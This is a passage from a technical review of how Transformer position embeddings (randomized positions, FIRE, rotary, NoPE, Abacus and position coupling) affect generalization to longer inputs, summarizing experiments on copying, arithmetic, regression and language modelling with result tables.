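If the problem is that the model was never trained on high positions, training could include them without using longer inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, tried this on tasks such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. They shifted the position numbers by a random amount, so that a 40-token input might get positions 301 to 340. This made the models more accurate on longer inputs, but not perfect. Removing the position embeddings had a similar effect.

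Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the remaining errors. A shallow Transformer can solve the task by using attention to add up the 1s and the feed-forward network to memorize which totals are even. A longer input can produce a total that never occurred in training, and familiar position numbers do not prevent this. Accuracy also dropped on inputs with unusual numbers of 1s, which is consistent with this explanation. A recurrent network, which only has to store "even" or "odd", was perfectly accurate at every length. So was a Transformer that wrote down the state after each symbol and had a bias toward recent tokens.

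Shifting every position by the same amount leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so two tokens in a 40-token input are never more than 39 places apart. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) increase the distances too. For an input of n tokens, they draw n different numbers from 1 to some large L, sort them, and use them as the positions.

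Suppose L is 20 and a training input has five tokens. The draw might be 14, 3, 17, 8 and 11, which is sorted to give the tokens positions 3, 8, 11, 14 and 17. A test input with nine tokens might get 2, 4, 5, 9, 10, 13, 15, 18 and 20. Over many draws, the model learns to handle every position up to 20, so none of the positions in the test input are new. The model also sees larger distances during training, since the first and last training tokens in this example are 14 apart instead of 4.

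The drawback is that the position numbers no longer give the true distance between tokens. In the training example, the numbers of neighboring tokens differ by 5, 3, 3 and 3, so the model can rely only on their order. That order is essential. Without the sorting step, accuracy with sinusoidal embeddings fell by 15.7 percentage points on average.

Ruoss and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks, including reversing strings, sorting and binary arithmetic. They trained encoders without a causal mask on inputs of 1 to 40 tokens, with L = 2,048, and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. In the table, "relative" is the distance-based scheme from Transformer-XL, an earlier model. Each pair of numbers is the accuracy in percent, first without randomization and then with it.

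| Task | Chance | Sinusoidal | Rotary | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 50 | 50.6 → 75.6 | 51.9 → 69.9 | 58.3 → 95.1 |
| Find the token missing from a repeated string | 50 | 51.3 → 52.5 | 56.5 → 88.7 | 54.0 → 100 |
| Binary addition | 50 | 49.8 → 64.4 | 50.4 → 60.2 | 54.3 → 64.5 |
| Sort | 20 | 30.1 → 100 | 30.6 → 99.6 | 91.9 → 100 |
| Even or odd number of 1s | 50 | 50.5 → 52.6 | 51.3 → 52.3 | 51.8 → 52.2 |

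Averaged over all 15 tasks, the best randomized embedding was 12.0 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary one. The largest gain was 43.5 points, on the missing-token task. These figures come from the best of 30 training runs for each embedding, and a typical run can be much less accurate. On string reversal, for instance, the randomized relative embedding reached 95.1 percent at best but averaged 77.1 percent across random seeds.

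The results weaken the claim that absolute embeddings fail because they encode absolute position. On string reversal, randomized sinusoidal embeddings beat every non-randomized relative embedding tested. Much of the failure seems to come from positions or distances absent from training, which can affect both kinds of embedding. Still, relative embeddings usually benefited most from randomization. Accuracy on the even-or-odd task stayed close to chance with every embedding, as Liu and colleagues' explanation would predict.

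Randomization requires the designer to know roughly how long inputs will get, because L must exceed the longest test input. Longer test inputs also still differ somewhat from the training inputs, because their positions are closer together. With L = 2,048, neighboring positions are about 50 apart on average in a 40-token input but only about 4 apart in a 500-token input.

### How FIRE rescales distances

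FIRE shrinks the distances in longer inputs to fit the range covered in training, instead of training on a wider range of positions. In its simplest form, the bias depends on the distance divided by the query's position, a fraction between 0 and 1. A token 1,000 places back from a query at position 2,000 gives 1/2, as does a token 4,000 places back from a query at position 8,000.

The full version of FIRE takes logarithms first, which enlarges the differences between nearby tokens. With the constant c set to 1, a token 63 places behind position 2,047 gives log 64 / log 2,048, or 6/11, about 0.55. Behind position 8,191, the same distance gives 6/13, about 0.46, and a token has to be about 135 places back to give 0.55. Exact distances matter more in short texts, so FIRE leaves them unscaled until the query passes a learned threshold. Beyond the threshold, the bias for a given distance changes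 with the query's position, so FIRE is not purely relative.

In their 2023 paper on FIRE, Li and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on web text in sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, FIRE's perplexity was 21.24, almost the same as at the training length, while Kerple, the next best scheme, reached 23.52. Rotary embedding did well up to 2,048 tokens and then deteriorated quickly. FIRE's learned biases favored nearby tokens in some heads and distant tokens in others. ALiBi's fixed penalty rules out favoring distant tokens.

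They also fine-tuned the models on sequences of 8,192 tokens for SCROLLS, a set of seven long-document tasks such as question answering and summarization. FIRE had the best average score, 25.64, followed by T5's bias at 24.14, no embedding at 22.56, rotary embedding at 20.38 and ALiBi at 15.06. ALiBi's low score agrees with the criticism by Chi and colleagues, since the answer in these tasks may be thousands of tokens back.

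### What training selects

The experiments so far show which embeddings work better, but not how training leads to the difference. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) studies this in a model small enough to analyze exactly. The input is a random sequence of symbols from an alphabet of 20, and the task is to output the symbol K places before the last one. For K = 2 and the input "c a d b e", the answer is "d".

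Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer model with one attention head on lengths from 8 to 16 and tested it on lengths up to 48. For K = 1, rotary embedding and a learned absolute table both gave perfect accuracy on the training lengths. Rotary embedding was still right 83 percent of the time at length 48, but the learned table was right only about 7 percent of the time on longer inputs, barely above the 5 percent expected by chance. Weights that solve the task at all these lengths exist for both embeddings, so the difference comes from the implicit bias of gradient descent, meaning which of the solutions that fit the training data it tends to find.

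For the absolute table, the reason is that inputs of up to 16 tokens never use the rows for later positions, so training never changes those rows except by shrinking them if it uses weight decay. At length 40, both the last token and the one the model needs have untrained rows. The head instead attends to a position inside the training range, much as the sinusoidal models of Chi and colleagues did. For K = 2 and strong weight decay, that position averaged 12.7, counting from 0, which is close to 13, the right position in a 16-token input. Stretching the trained table over the longer input did not help.

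Rotary embedding behaves differently because its score depends only on distance. Singh and colleagues found that training gives all the keys a large common part, which they call a carrier, and gives the queries nearly the same common part, rotated to match the target distance. For example, if one pair of entries turns by 10 degrees per token and the target distance K is 3, training turns the queries' common part back by 30 degrees. The embedding then turns the query forward by 30 degrees more than a key three places earlier, so the two common parts line up. This happens at positions 10 and 7 and also at positions 40 and 37.

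With many pairs of entries, the average score at distance r is proportional to

Σᵢ pᵢ cos((r − K)θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the rotation per token of pair i, and the weights pᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Every cosine equals 1 at r = K, so no other distance can have a higher average score, even one that never occurred in training. In the trained models, the head attended most to the correct distance in every run and at every length.

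Accuracy still erodes because attention has to share its weight among more tokens. If each of the other L − 1 tokens gets on average a fraction c of the target's unnormalized weight, the target's share is

1 / (1 + c(L − 1))

With c = 0.02, close to the value Singh and colleagues fitted for K = 1, the share is 0.77 at length 16, 0.52 at length 48 and 0.05 at length 1,000. The peak stays in the right place but gets lower. For K = 2, the measured share fell only from 0.83 to 0.69 between lengths 16 and 48, and the answers remained correct. The share falls more slowly in wider heads because their extra pairs of entries make the peak sharper.

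Other relative schemes also followed the same rule at longer lengths as at shorter ones, but the rule was not always correct. ALiBi was about 97 percent accurate for K = 1 and only 11 to 13 percent accurate for K = 2, because its penalty always favors the nearer token. T5's bias learned both distances, but its accuracy fell to 44 percent as a growing number of distant tokens shared the last bucket.

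The result also held in a Transformer with two layers and four heads that had to shift a whole sequence by three places. At length 48, the model was still 100 percent accurate with rotary embedding but only 37 percent accurate with the absolute table, roughly the share of positions it had seen in training.

The study explains the success of rotary embeddings better than the general failure of absolute ones. An untrained row contains no information about the task, so the absolute model would fail under almost any training method. Sinusoidal embeddings have no untrained rows, and Singh and colleagues did not test them. They also do not explain why gradient descent finds the common direction. Softmax seems necessary for this. When they replaced softmax with unnormalized scores, the rotary model was 96 percent accurate on training lengths for K = 2 but 7 percent at length 48.

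### Why rotary embedding succeeds here and fails elsewhere

Rotary embedding extrapolates poorly in most of the other experiments. Kazemnejad and colleagues found the same on small reasoning tasks. The set-ups differ in several ways.

| Study | Training length | Task | Absolute embedding on longer inputs | Rotary on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 8–16 | copy the symbol one place back | about 7% correct (learned) | 83% correct at length 48 |
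| Ruoss and colleagues | 1–40 | reverse a string | 50.6% correct (sinusoidal) | 51.9% correct, lengths 41–500 |
| Press and colleagues | 512 | predict Wikipedia text | gains end after 20 more tokens (sinusoidal) | gains end after 200 more tokens |
| Chi and colleagues | 512 | predict scientific papers | perplexity 1,070 at length 1,024 (sinusoidal) | perplexity 16 at length 1,024 |

Whether rotary embedding is "as bad as" an absolute one depends partly on the measure. Both score close to chance on string reversal, so that task can't separate them. Perplexity can keep rising as a model gets worse, and it is far higher with sinusoidal embeddings than with rotary. In the language experiments, rotary embedding looks bad mainly in comparison with Kerple, Sandwich and T5's bias.

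The tasks also differ in the distances they involve. In Singh and colleagues' task, the relevant symbol is always a few places back, a distance that occurs in every training example. Ruoss and colleagues' encoder reverses a string by filling empty slots after the input, so the first symbol has to move 79 places in a 40-token string and 999 places in a 500-token string. Reversing strings longer than those in training therefore involves distances that did not occur in training. Language is somewhere in between, because much of it, but not all, depends on nearby words.

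Distances not seen in training can also do harm when the model doesn't need to attend to tokens that far away. In the copying task, the common direction keeps the average scores at these distances below the target's. But a language model's heads also have to match content, and a rotation angle outside the training range could give an irrelevant distant token a high score.

Singh and colleagues attribute the decline of large rotary models on long inputs to the thinning of attention that they measured, but this cannot be the whole explanation. In the experiments of Chi and colleagues, doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 tokens tripled the rotary model's perplexity, while the models using Kerple and T5's bias improved, even though their attention was also spread over twice as many tokens. Randomized positions raised rotary accuracy on the missing-token task from 56.5 to 88.7 percent without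 reducing the number of tokens in a test input. Unfamiliar angles must therefore account for a good part of the failure, which is why common methods for extending the context of large rotary models rescale the angles.

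## The case for leaving position embeddings out

If unfamiliar position vectors and angles cause much of the failure on longer inputs, the simplest remedy is to remove position embeddings. A decoder must then infer order from its causal mask, which in theory is enough to recover every token's position. In practice, removing the embeddings helps only if the model learns to do this in ordinary training, and if the method it learns works better on longer inputs than an explicit embedding.

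### Language models trained without position embeddings

Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) addressed the first of these points in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*. They trained decoders from scratch to predict the next token, varying only the position embedding between them. The table gives perplexity at the training length, which was 512 tokens for Wikipedia and 1,024 for the Pile, a mixed collection of English text.

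| Embedding | Wikipedia, 247 million parameters | The Pile, 125 million | The Pile, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 |
| Learned absolute | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 |
| Sinusoidal | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 |

The model without a position embedding always comes last, but often by very little. For comparison, two runs of the same sinusoidal model on Wikipedia can differ by up to 0.9 from the random seed alone. The gap to ALiBi shrinks from 2.21 to 0.59 as the model grows, but it widens with sequence length. In the largest model, it is 0.33 at 256 tokens and 0.81 at 2,048.

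The causal mask seems to let Transformers work without position embeddings. When Haviv and colleagues trained an encoder without a causal mask to fill in missing words, its perplexity was about 4 with any of the three types of position embedding and 147 with none.

A small separate network was trained to predict each token's position from its vector inside the 1.3-billion-parameter decoder. Its predictions were no better than chance after the first layer, but much better within four layers. By the middle of the model, they were about as accurate as for a model with learned embeddings. The proofs that a mask reveals position need only one layer, so the trained model evidently computes position in a different way.

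The guesses became less precise toward the end of the sequence, as one would expect if the model represents position t by something like 1/t. The values 1/10 and 1/11 differ by almost 0.01, but 1/1000 and 1/1001 differ by only about a millionth.

The model also relies on order. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the text before a randomly chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the correct token typically got about a thousandth of its former probability.

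### Ten small tasks

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested longer inputs, which Haviv and colleagues had not done, and found the strongest evidence so far for leaving position embeddings out. They compared NoPE with sinusoidal absolute embeddings, rotary embedding, ALiBi and T5's bias in decoders with 12 layers and about 107 million parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100,000 examples of a single task, and ran each combination of task and embedding with three random seeds.

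| Group | Tasks | Training lengths | Test lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | copying, reversing | up to 20 | up to 40 |
| Mathematics and reasoning | addition, polynomials, sorting, summation, parity, LEGO | up to 8 | up to 16 |
| Older test sets | SCAN, PCFG | the shorter examples | the longer examples |

In the summation task, the model adds up a list of digits and gives only the last digit of the total. LEGO gives the model a chain of assignments, such as "a = −1; b = −a; c = +b", and asks for the value of one variable. SCAN turns commands like "jump twice and run left" into a list of actions, and PCFG applies a series of editing operations to a string. The middle group was limited to 8 to save memory, because the models also had to solve these tasks with long scratchpads.

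Most models were perfect or nearly perfect on the training lengths, whatever their embedding. They differed on longer inputs, where Kazemnejad and colleagues ranked the five schemes on each task. They summarized the rankings as a mean reciprocal rank, which counts first place as 1, second as 1/2, and so on down to 1/5.

| Scheme | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| NoPE | 0.69 |
| T5 bias | 0.55 |
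| ALiBi | 0.50 |
| Rotary | 0.33 |
| Sinusoidal absolute | 0.22 |

NoPE was the best scheme overall, but its score of 0.69 means that it came first in only about 40 to 60 percent of the comparisons. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe it as matching or beating T5's bias. Unlike T5's bias, it adds no computation. The score of 0.22 means that absolute embeddings almost always came last or second to last. Rotary embedding did only slightly better, even though it encodes distance.

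But ranks don't show how accurate the models were, since a scheme ranks first whether it beats the next one by 90 percent to 10 or by 12 percent to 10. On addition, accuracy on longer problems was at most about 20 percent for every scheme, with or without a scratchpad. On summation, where guessing gives about 10 percent, it was at most about 40 percent. NoPE's good rank on such tasks means it failed less badly than the others, which matches the partial improvement Liu and colleagues got from removing the embeddings.

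There are two other reasons for caution. Performance at twice the training length is weak evidence of performance at ten times that length. The models were also small, and each was trained on only one task. When Kazemnejad and colleagues later trained billion-parameter language models, NoPE no longer had a clear lead over ALiBi.

### What NoPE learns to attend to

A NoPE decoder could in principle imitate either an absolute or a relative embedding. To find out which one training favors, Kazemnejad and colleagues gave the same SCAN examples to two models at a time and compared their attention weights. For the weights P and Q that two heads give to the same tokens, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

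JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ Pⱼ log(Pⱼ / Mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ / Mⱼ), with Mⱼ = (Pⱼ + Qⱼ) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 for identical weights and 1 for weights that never fall on the same token. If one head puts all its weight on the previous token and another splits it equally between the previous token and the one before that, the divergence is about 0.31.

They compared every head in a layer of one model with every head in the same layer of the other, averaging the divergence over all positions. They took the smallest average as the distance between the two layers. By this measure, NoPE was closest to T5's bias and furthest from rotary and absolute embeddings, in every layer and at every length. They conclude that NoPE learns to represent positions in a relative way.

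The measure is weak evidence for that conclusion because it counts only the most similar of the 144 pairs of heads between two layers with 12 heads each. For example, two layers can be close because each has one head that always attends to the previous token, even if the other 11 heads have nothing in common.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured how far back attention went, across all heads, in models that solved addition problems with a scratchpad. They expressed each distance as a fraction of the text so far. With NoPE and T5's bias, the distances formed two clusters, one close to the current token and one far back. With ALiBi, most attention stayed close. With rotary and absolute embeddings, attention was spread more evenly over all distances.

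Attention in two clusters makes sense for this task because a model needs both the carry it has just written and two digits of the original problem, at the start of the text, to compute the next digit. NoPE and T5's bias were also the most accurate on this task, but this does not show that the attention pattern is the reason.

### Scratchpads helped only with addition

A chain of thought greatly increases what a Transformer can compute in theory, so it might also make the choice of embedding unimportant. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this on the mathematics and reasoning tasks. For addition, each step of their scratchpad had up to five parts: the digits to add, the calculation, the digit of the result, the new carry and the rest of the problem. They trained every scheme on several formats, each with a different combination of these parts. The scratchpad improved accuracy on longer inputs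 only for addition, where every format helped all five schemes, but no single format was the best for all of them.

One likely reason is that the scratchpad's steps also take up positions. A problem slightly larger than those in training adds many more new positions to the scratchpad, so the model still needs to handle positions in a way that generalizes.

### In-context regression

Removing position embeddings also helps when length is the number of examples in the prompt. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained small decoders to do linear regression from such examples. Each prompt lists vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, each followed by the value w · x for a hidden vector w. The model has to work out w from the examples and predict the value for a new x.

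Models trained with position embeddings on prompts of up to 40 examples did much worse on longer prompts. Removing the embeddings significantly improved performance on longer prompts and left it about the same at the training lengths. Panwar and colleagues therefore left position embeddings out of their other experiments by default.

In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), models were trained on prompts with fewer than 44 examples, and those without position embeddings could handle longer prompts. Models with GPT-2's position embeddings also improved significantly at positions whose embeddings had occurred in training, even if no training prompt had been that long. Much of the trouble with longer prompts therefore came from unfamiliar embeddings rather than from length itself.

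Regression is close to an ideal case for NoPE, however, because the order of the examples does not affect the right answer. Panwar and colleagues confirmed that shuffling the examples did not change their model's accuracy. The model only has to match each vector with the value that follows it. Copying or reversing a list requires much more information about order.

### How attention spreads on long inputs

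Without position embeddings, a longer input contains no unfamiliar position signals, but attention still divides its weight among more tokens. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, found that this sets a fairly low limit on length generalization. They called the effect in the 2023 study "extremely weak" and tested a model ten times as large on ordinary text.

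"Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding" describes a version of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and rotary embedding, that used the same design and training data but no position embedding (NoPE). It was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that length, the two models performed equally well on common-sense questions, with average scores of 46.2 and 46.1 percent. The NoPE model could handle texts up to about 20 percent longer before its perplexity rose significantly, compared with 10 percent for the rotary model.

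To find out why it failed, Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over k tokens has entropy log k, so a rise in entropy means that the weight is spread over more tokens. In both models, entropy began to climb steeply at the same length as perplexity.

If spreading is the cause, sharpening attention should help. Wang and colleagues multiplied all attention scores by a constant λ without retraining the model. For a token that scores 5 points higher than each of 9,999 others, λ = 1.8 raises its attention weight from 1.5 to 45 percent. The table shows perplexity on books.

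| Model | 2K tokens | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 14.5 | 491 | 489 | 600 |
| NoPE | 14.6 | 327 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, λ = 1.2 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 514 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, λ = 1.8 | 30.4 | 42.4 | 69.1 | 199 |
| NoPE, a tuned λ for each head | 18.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 30.4 |
| Rotary, angles rescaled (YaRN) | 14.5 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

Multiplying the scores by 1.2 almost completely repaired the NoPE model at twice its training length, which is good evidence that spreading caused the failure there. For the rotary model, no multiplier λ from 0.8 to 1.4 changed the length at which it failed, but rescaling its angles did. The two models thus fail for different reasons, which supports the view that unfamiliar angles are the main problem for rotary embedding.

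Larger factors make attention too narrow on short texts. With λ = 1.8, perplexity at the training length doubles. Different heads need different amounts of sharpening, so Wang and colleagues also tuned a separate factor for each of the 704 heads, using 0.03 percent as much text as the original training. This works much better, but the rotary model with rescaled angles still does better at every length and needs no tuning.

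The log n factor in the theoretical model of Jiang and colleagues is a similar remedy. Going from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens would raise that factor by only 27 percent, but Wang and colleagues estimate that their model needs an increase of about 80 percent. A plain log n factor therefore grows too slowly to correct the spread of attention in a trained model.

NoPE did better at retrieval. Wang and colleagues asked models to find a five-digit number hidden among irrelevant sentences. The rotary model failed as soon as the text exceeded its training length. The original NoPE model still performed well at up to twice its training length, even though its perplexity on books at that length was 327. A model can evidently retrieve a distinctive item from a text too long for it to predict well.

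### New distances at a fixed length

In most of these experiments, longer inputs bring new positions, new distances and more tokens at once. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) keeps the context at 256 tokens and changes only the distance between the tokens that belong together.

The sequences consist mostly of random numbers and contain two markers. At the second marker, the model must repeat the ten numbers that came just before the first. In another version of the task, it repeats only the even ones. The markers were 15 to 25 tokens apart in training and up to 120 apart in the tests. The models had eight layers, eight heads and vectors with 512 entries.

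NoPE, ALiBi and rotary embedding all gave high accuracy at the delays used in training. At other delays, NoPE was the most accurate and rotary embedding the least in both versions of the task. The order was the same in the 2023 study.

Rotary embedding's weakness here is surprising, because the context is no longer than in training and, as Nevermann and Gros point out, none of the rotation angles are new. They do not identify the cause, but the analysis by Singh and colleagues suggests one. In this task, each number to be copied is about ten places further back than the delay, so during training it is always about 25 to 35 places back. A model can learn to look for the numbers before the previous marker, which works at any delay, or to look 25 to 35 places back, which works only for the delays seen in training. Rotary embedding makes it easy to learn a preference for particular distances.

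Training on more delays helped the models handle longer new delays, but with diminishing returns. As Nevermann and Gros increased the longest training delay in steps from 5 to 50, accuracy outside the training range fell relative to accuracy within it.

Training on ordinary copying with delays of 15 to 25 and selective copying with delays of 45 to 55 at the same time gave mixed results. The NoPE and ALiBi models got better at ordinary copying at the longer delays but worse at delays of 15 to 25. The rotary models gained little from the added selective copying, but they did not lose accuracy within their training range.

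The study confirms the 2023 ranking of these three schemes on inputs whose positions all appeared in training. It did not test NoPE on longer inputs or include T5's bias, NoPE's closest rival. The scoring was also more lenient, because the models saw the correct earlier numbers when predicting each new one, so one mistake could not lead to another. The main results also come from the best of five training runs, although the runs differed little.

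However, when Nevermann and Gros shrank the vectors in steps from 512 entries to 32, the smallest NoPE models struggled to learn the task even at the delays used in training, while models with ALiBi or rotary embedding were much more stable. A NoPE model has to use part of its capacity to work out positions that other models are given. That would also explain why ALiBi's advantage in Haviv and colleagues' experiments was largest in the smallest model.

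## The case for matching the embedding to the task

No position embedding performs best in every experiment. T5's bias and FIRE did well on long documents, rotary embedding did well at copying a symbol from a fixed distance, and NoPE was the most accurate on Nevermann and Gros's delayed copying task. One explanation is that tasks differ in which tokens a model has to find. On this view, an embedding helps when it makes those tokens easy to find at every sequence length.

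The usual test case is adding long numbers. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that no scheme got more than about 20 percent of longer sums right. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists an earlier result that extended addition by a single digit, from 10 to 11. Yet each column combines only two digits and a carry, which makes 200 possible cases, and short sums cover all of them. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right digits to add.

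### Which digits a model must align

Many studies of addition write numbers backwards, with the units first, because carries start at the units and the model writes its answer one token at a time. In this format, with zeros as padding, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes the prompt 356+940= and the answer 2070. To write the tens digit of the answer, the model needs the tens digits of both numbers, 5 and 4, and the carry from the units. The table shows where those digits are in this sum and in a sum of two 30-digit numbers.

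| | 3-digit numbers | 30-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first number's tens digit | 2 | 2 |
| Position of the second number's tens digit | 6 | 33 |
| Position of the answer's tens digit | 10 | 64 |
| Distance back to the second number's tens digit | 3 | 30 |
| Distance back to the first number's tens digit | 7 | 61 |

When two n-digit numbers are added, their tens digits are 2n + 1 and n tokens back from the last token before the answer's tens digit. A rule based on fixed positions or fixed distances therefore fails on longer sums. The model would have to work out n and use it to locate the digits, and what it learns about doing this at one length may not carry over to another.

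The errors fit this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained models on sums of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11, the models often added digits next to the ones they should have added. Writing the matching digits side by side in the prompt did not help, because the errors then moved to neighbouring digits of the answer.

### Index hints

One remedy is to write the alignment into the text. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, put a letter in front of every digit, with the same letter for the same column. They were testing a conjecture that Transformers generalize on tasks with short programs in RASP-L, a language modelled on attention. With hints and a reversed answer, the sum becomes

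a0b6c5d3 + a0b0c4d9 = d2c0b7a0

After writing the hint c, the model can find the earlier c's and read the digits that follow them, 5 and 4. Transformers readily learn to find an earlier copy of the current token and use what came after it. To work out the carry, the model compares the 3 and 9 in column d with the 2 it wrote there. These steps are the same for sums of any length. In training, the hints start at a random point in a fixed list of symbols, so that short sums together cover the whole list.

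Without hints, the models did no better than chance on sums only five tokens longer than those in training. With hints and reversed answers, most of the 20 runs got perfect accuracy on 50-digit sums once the training sums went beyond 40 digits. These 50-digit sums were hard because a carry passed through every column. Models that wrote the answer in the normal order failed on them unless the training data contained many long carries.

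### How much the results vary between runs

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues combined four techniques: index hints, reversed digits, FIRE and the randomized positions of Ruoss and colleagues. A model with 25 million parameters, trained this way on sums of up to 40 digits, got more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums exactly right. When NoPE, rotary embedding or Kerple replaced FIRE, accuracy fell visibly beyond 60 digits. This contradicts the earlier finding that NoPE does best on small tasks.

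Hints were necessary with every embedding. Without them, FIRE and NoPE did poorly even on 40-digit sums, a length used in training. Other techniques helped only some embeddings. Randomized positions, for example, improved FIRE but made Kerple much worse. Models trained on longer sums also generalized further beyond their training length. Those trained on up to 10 digits did not get past 10, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits reached 25, 45 and 100.

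However, the 98 percent figure comes from the best of ten runs. All ten used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. Every run fit the training sums perfectly, but accuracy on longer sums varied widely. The order of the training data also affected accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of initial weights with five data orders, the results again differed greatly, although some initial weights did well with any order. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes results ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0 percent at 90. A model ten times as large was no more consistent.

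The result therefore shows that training can find weights that work at 100 digits, but not that it usually does. Accuracy on short sums cannot identify which runs will do so, because all runs get those sums right.

### Abacus embeddings and position coupling

Index hints double the length of the text, and the model has to write the hints as well as the digits. McLeish and colleagues put the same information into the position embedding instead. Their Abacus embeddings restart the position count at the beginning of each number. McLeish and colleagues also reverse all numbers and use no padding, so the example becomes 356+94=207.

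| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three tens digits now have position 2. The model looks up a learned vector for each position, so this is still an absolute embedding with a different way of counting. During training, the count for every number in the sum starts at the same random value from 1 to 100. If it starts at 58, the digits of 356 get positions 58, 59 and 60. With numbers of up to 20 digits, the model therefore learns vectors for positions up to about 120.

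Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, independently proposed a very similar scheme. They pad the numbers with zeros, reverse only the answer, and give positions to the plus and equals signs as well. If the count happens to start at 6, the example looks like this:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

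Suppose the model has just written the 0 in the tens place, at position 7, and the hundreds digit comes next. One attention head attends to the digits one position lower, at 6, which are 6 and 0 and add up to 6. Another head attends to position 7, where 5 + 4 is 9 but the answer has a 0. The total in that column must have been 10, so there is a carry, and the next digit is 6 + 1 = 7. The same two lookups work for every column of every sum.

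Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with two heads is enough to add numbers of up to 2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits, where d is the length of the token vectors. With d = 57, that is about a million digits. A model they trained on short sums learned two attention patterns much like those in the proof. By contrast, a single layer without position embeddings ignores the order of the earlier tokens, so it must begin its answers to "12+34=" and "13+24=" with the same digit. It can get at most 6.2 percent of 3-digit sums and 0.13 percent of 5-digit sums right.

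The table compares the results on addition. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right.

| Method | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Accuracy | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index hints | just over 40 digits | 50 digits | perfect in most runs | 20 |
| Index hints, FIRE, randomized positions | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | best of 10 |
| Abacus | 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 92.9% | mean of 3 |
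| Abacus, looped model | 20 digits | up to 100 digits | 99.1% | mean of 3 |
| Abacus, looped model | 20 digits | 120 digits | 95% or more | each of 5 |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | median of 8 |

The looped model applies the same layers repeatedly and adds the input again at each layer. Abacus and position coupling are also more reliable than the combination with FIRE, because their figures are not the best of many runs.

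Cho and colleagues also tested competing methods trained on the same lengths. In their implementation, index hints worked up to 50 digits and failed completely from 70. A more informative comparison is with an ordinary absolute embedding that starts counting at a random number. Like coupling, this trains the vectors for all positions, but it does not align the columns. It generalized poorly, so unfamiliar positions are not the only reason models fail on longer addition problems.

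Both schemes have a maximum length that the designer chooses in advance. The vectors for positions beyond the highest one seen in training are untrained, as in any learned absolute embedding. The highest positions seen in training can also cause errors, because training rarely updates their vectors.

### Inputs that grow in more than one way

If an embedding helps by marking the positions a task needs, it should help less when the input grows in a way it does not mark. Sorting can test this prediction. McLeish and colleagues trained models to sort lists of up to 10 numbers with up to 10 digits each, then tested them on longer numbers, longer lists, or both.

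| Test | FIRE | Abacus | Abacus and FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers of up to 30 digits | 55.3% | 68.6% | 67.3% |
| Lists of up to 30 numbers | 21.4% | 9.7% | 21.1% |
| Both | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Abacus positions restart with each number, so they do not show which item of the list a digit belongs to. As expected, they helped with longer numbers but did worse than FIRE on longer lists.

To add a long list of numbers, a model needs to know each digit's column and which number in the list the digit belongs to. In the follow-up paper *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) give every token a position number for each. The model also writes running totals in a scratchpad, with their digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the sequence is 057+048+096=000>750>501>102.

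| Part of the sequence | Column numbers | Place in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 057+ | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| 048+ | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| 096 | 4, 3, 2 | 3 |
| =000 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| >750 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| >501 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| >102 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

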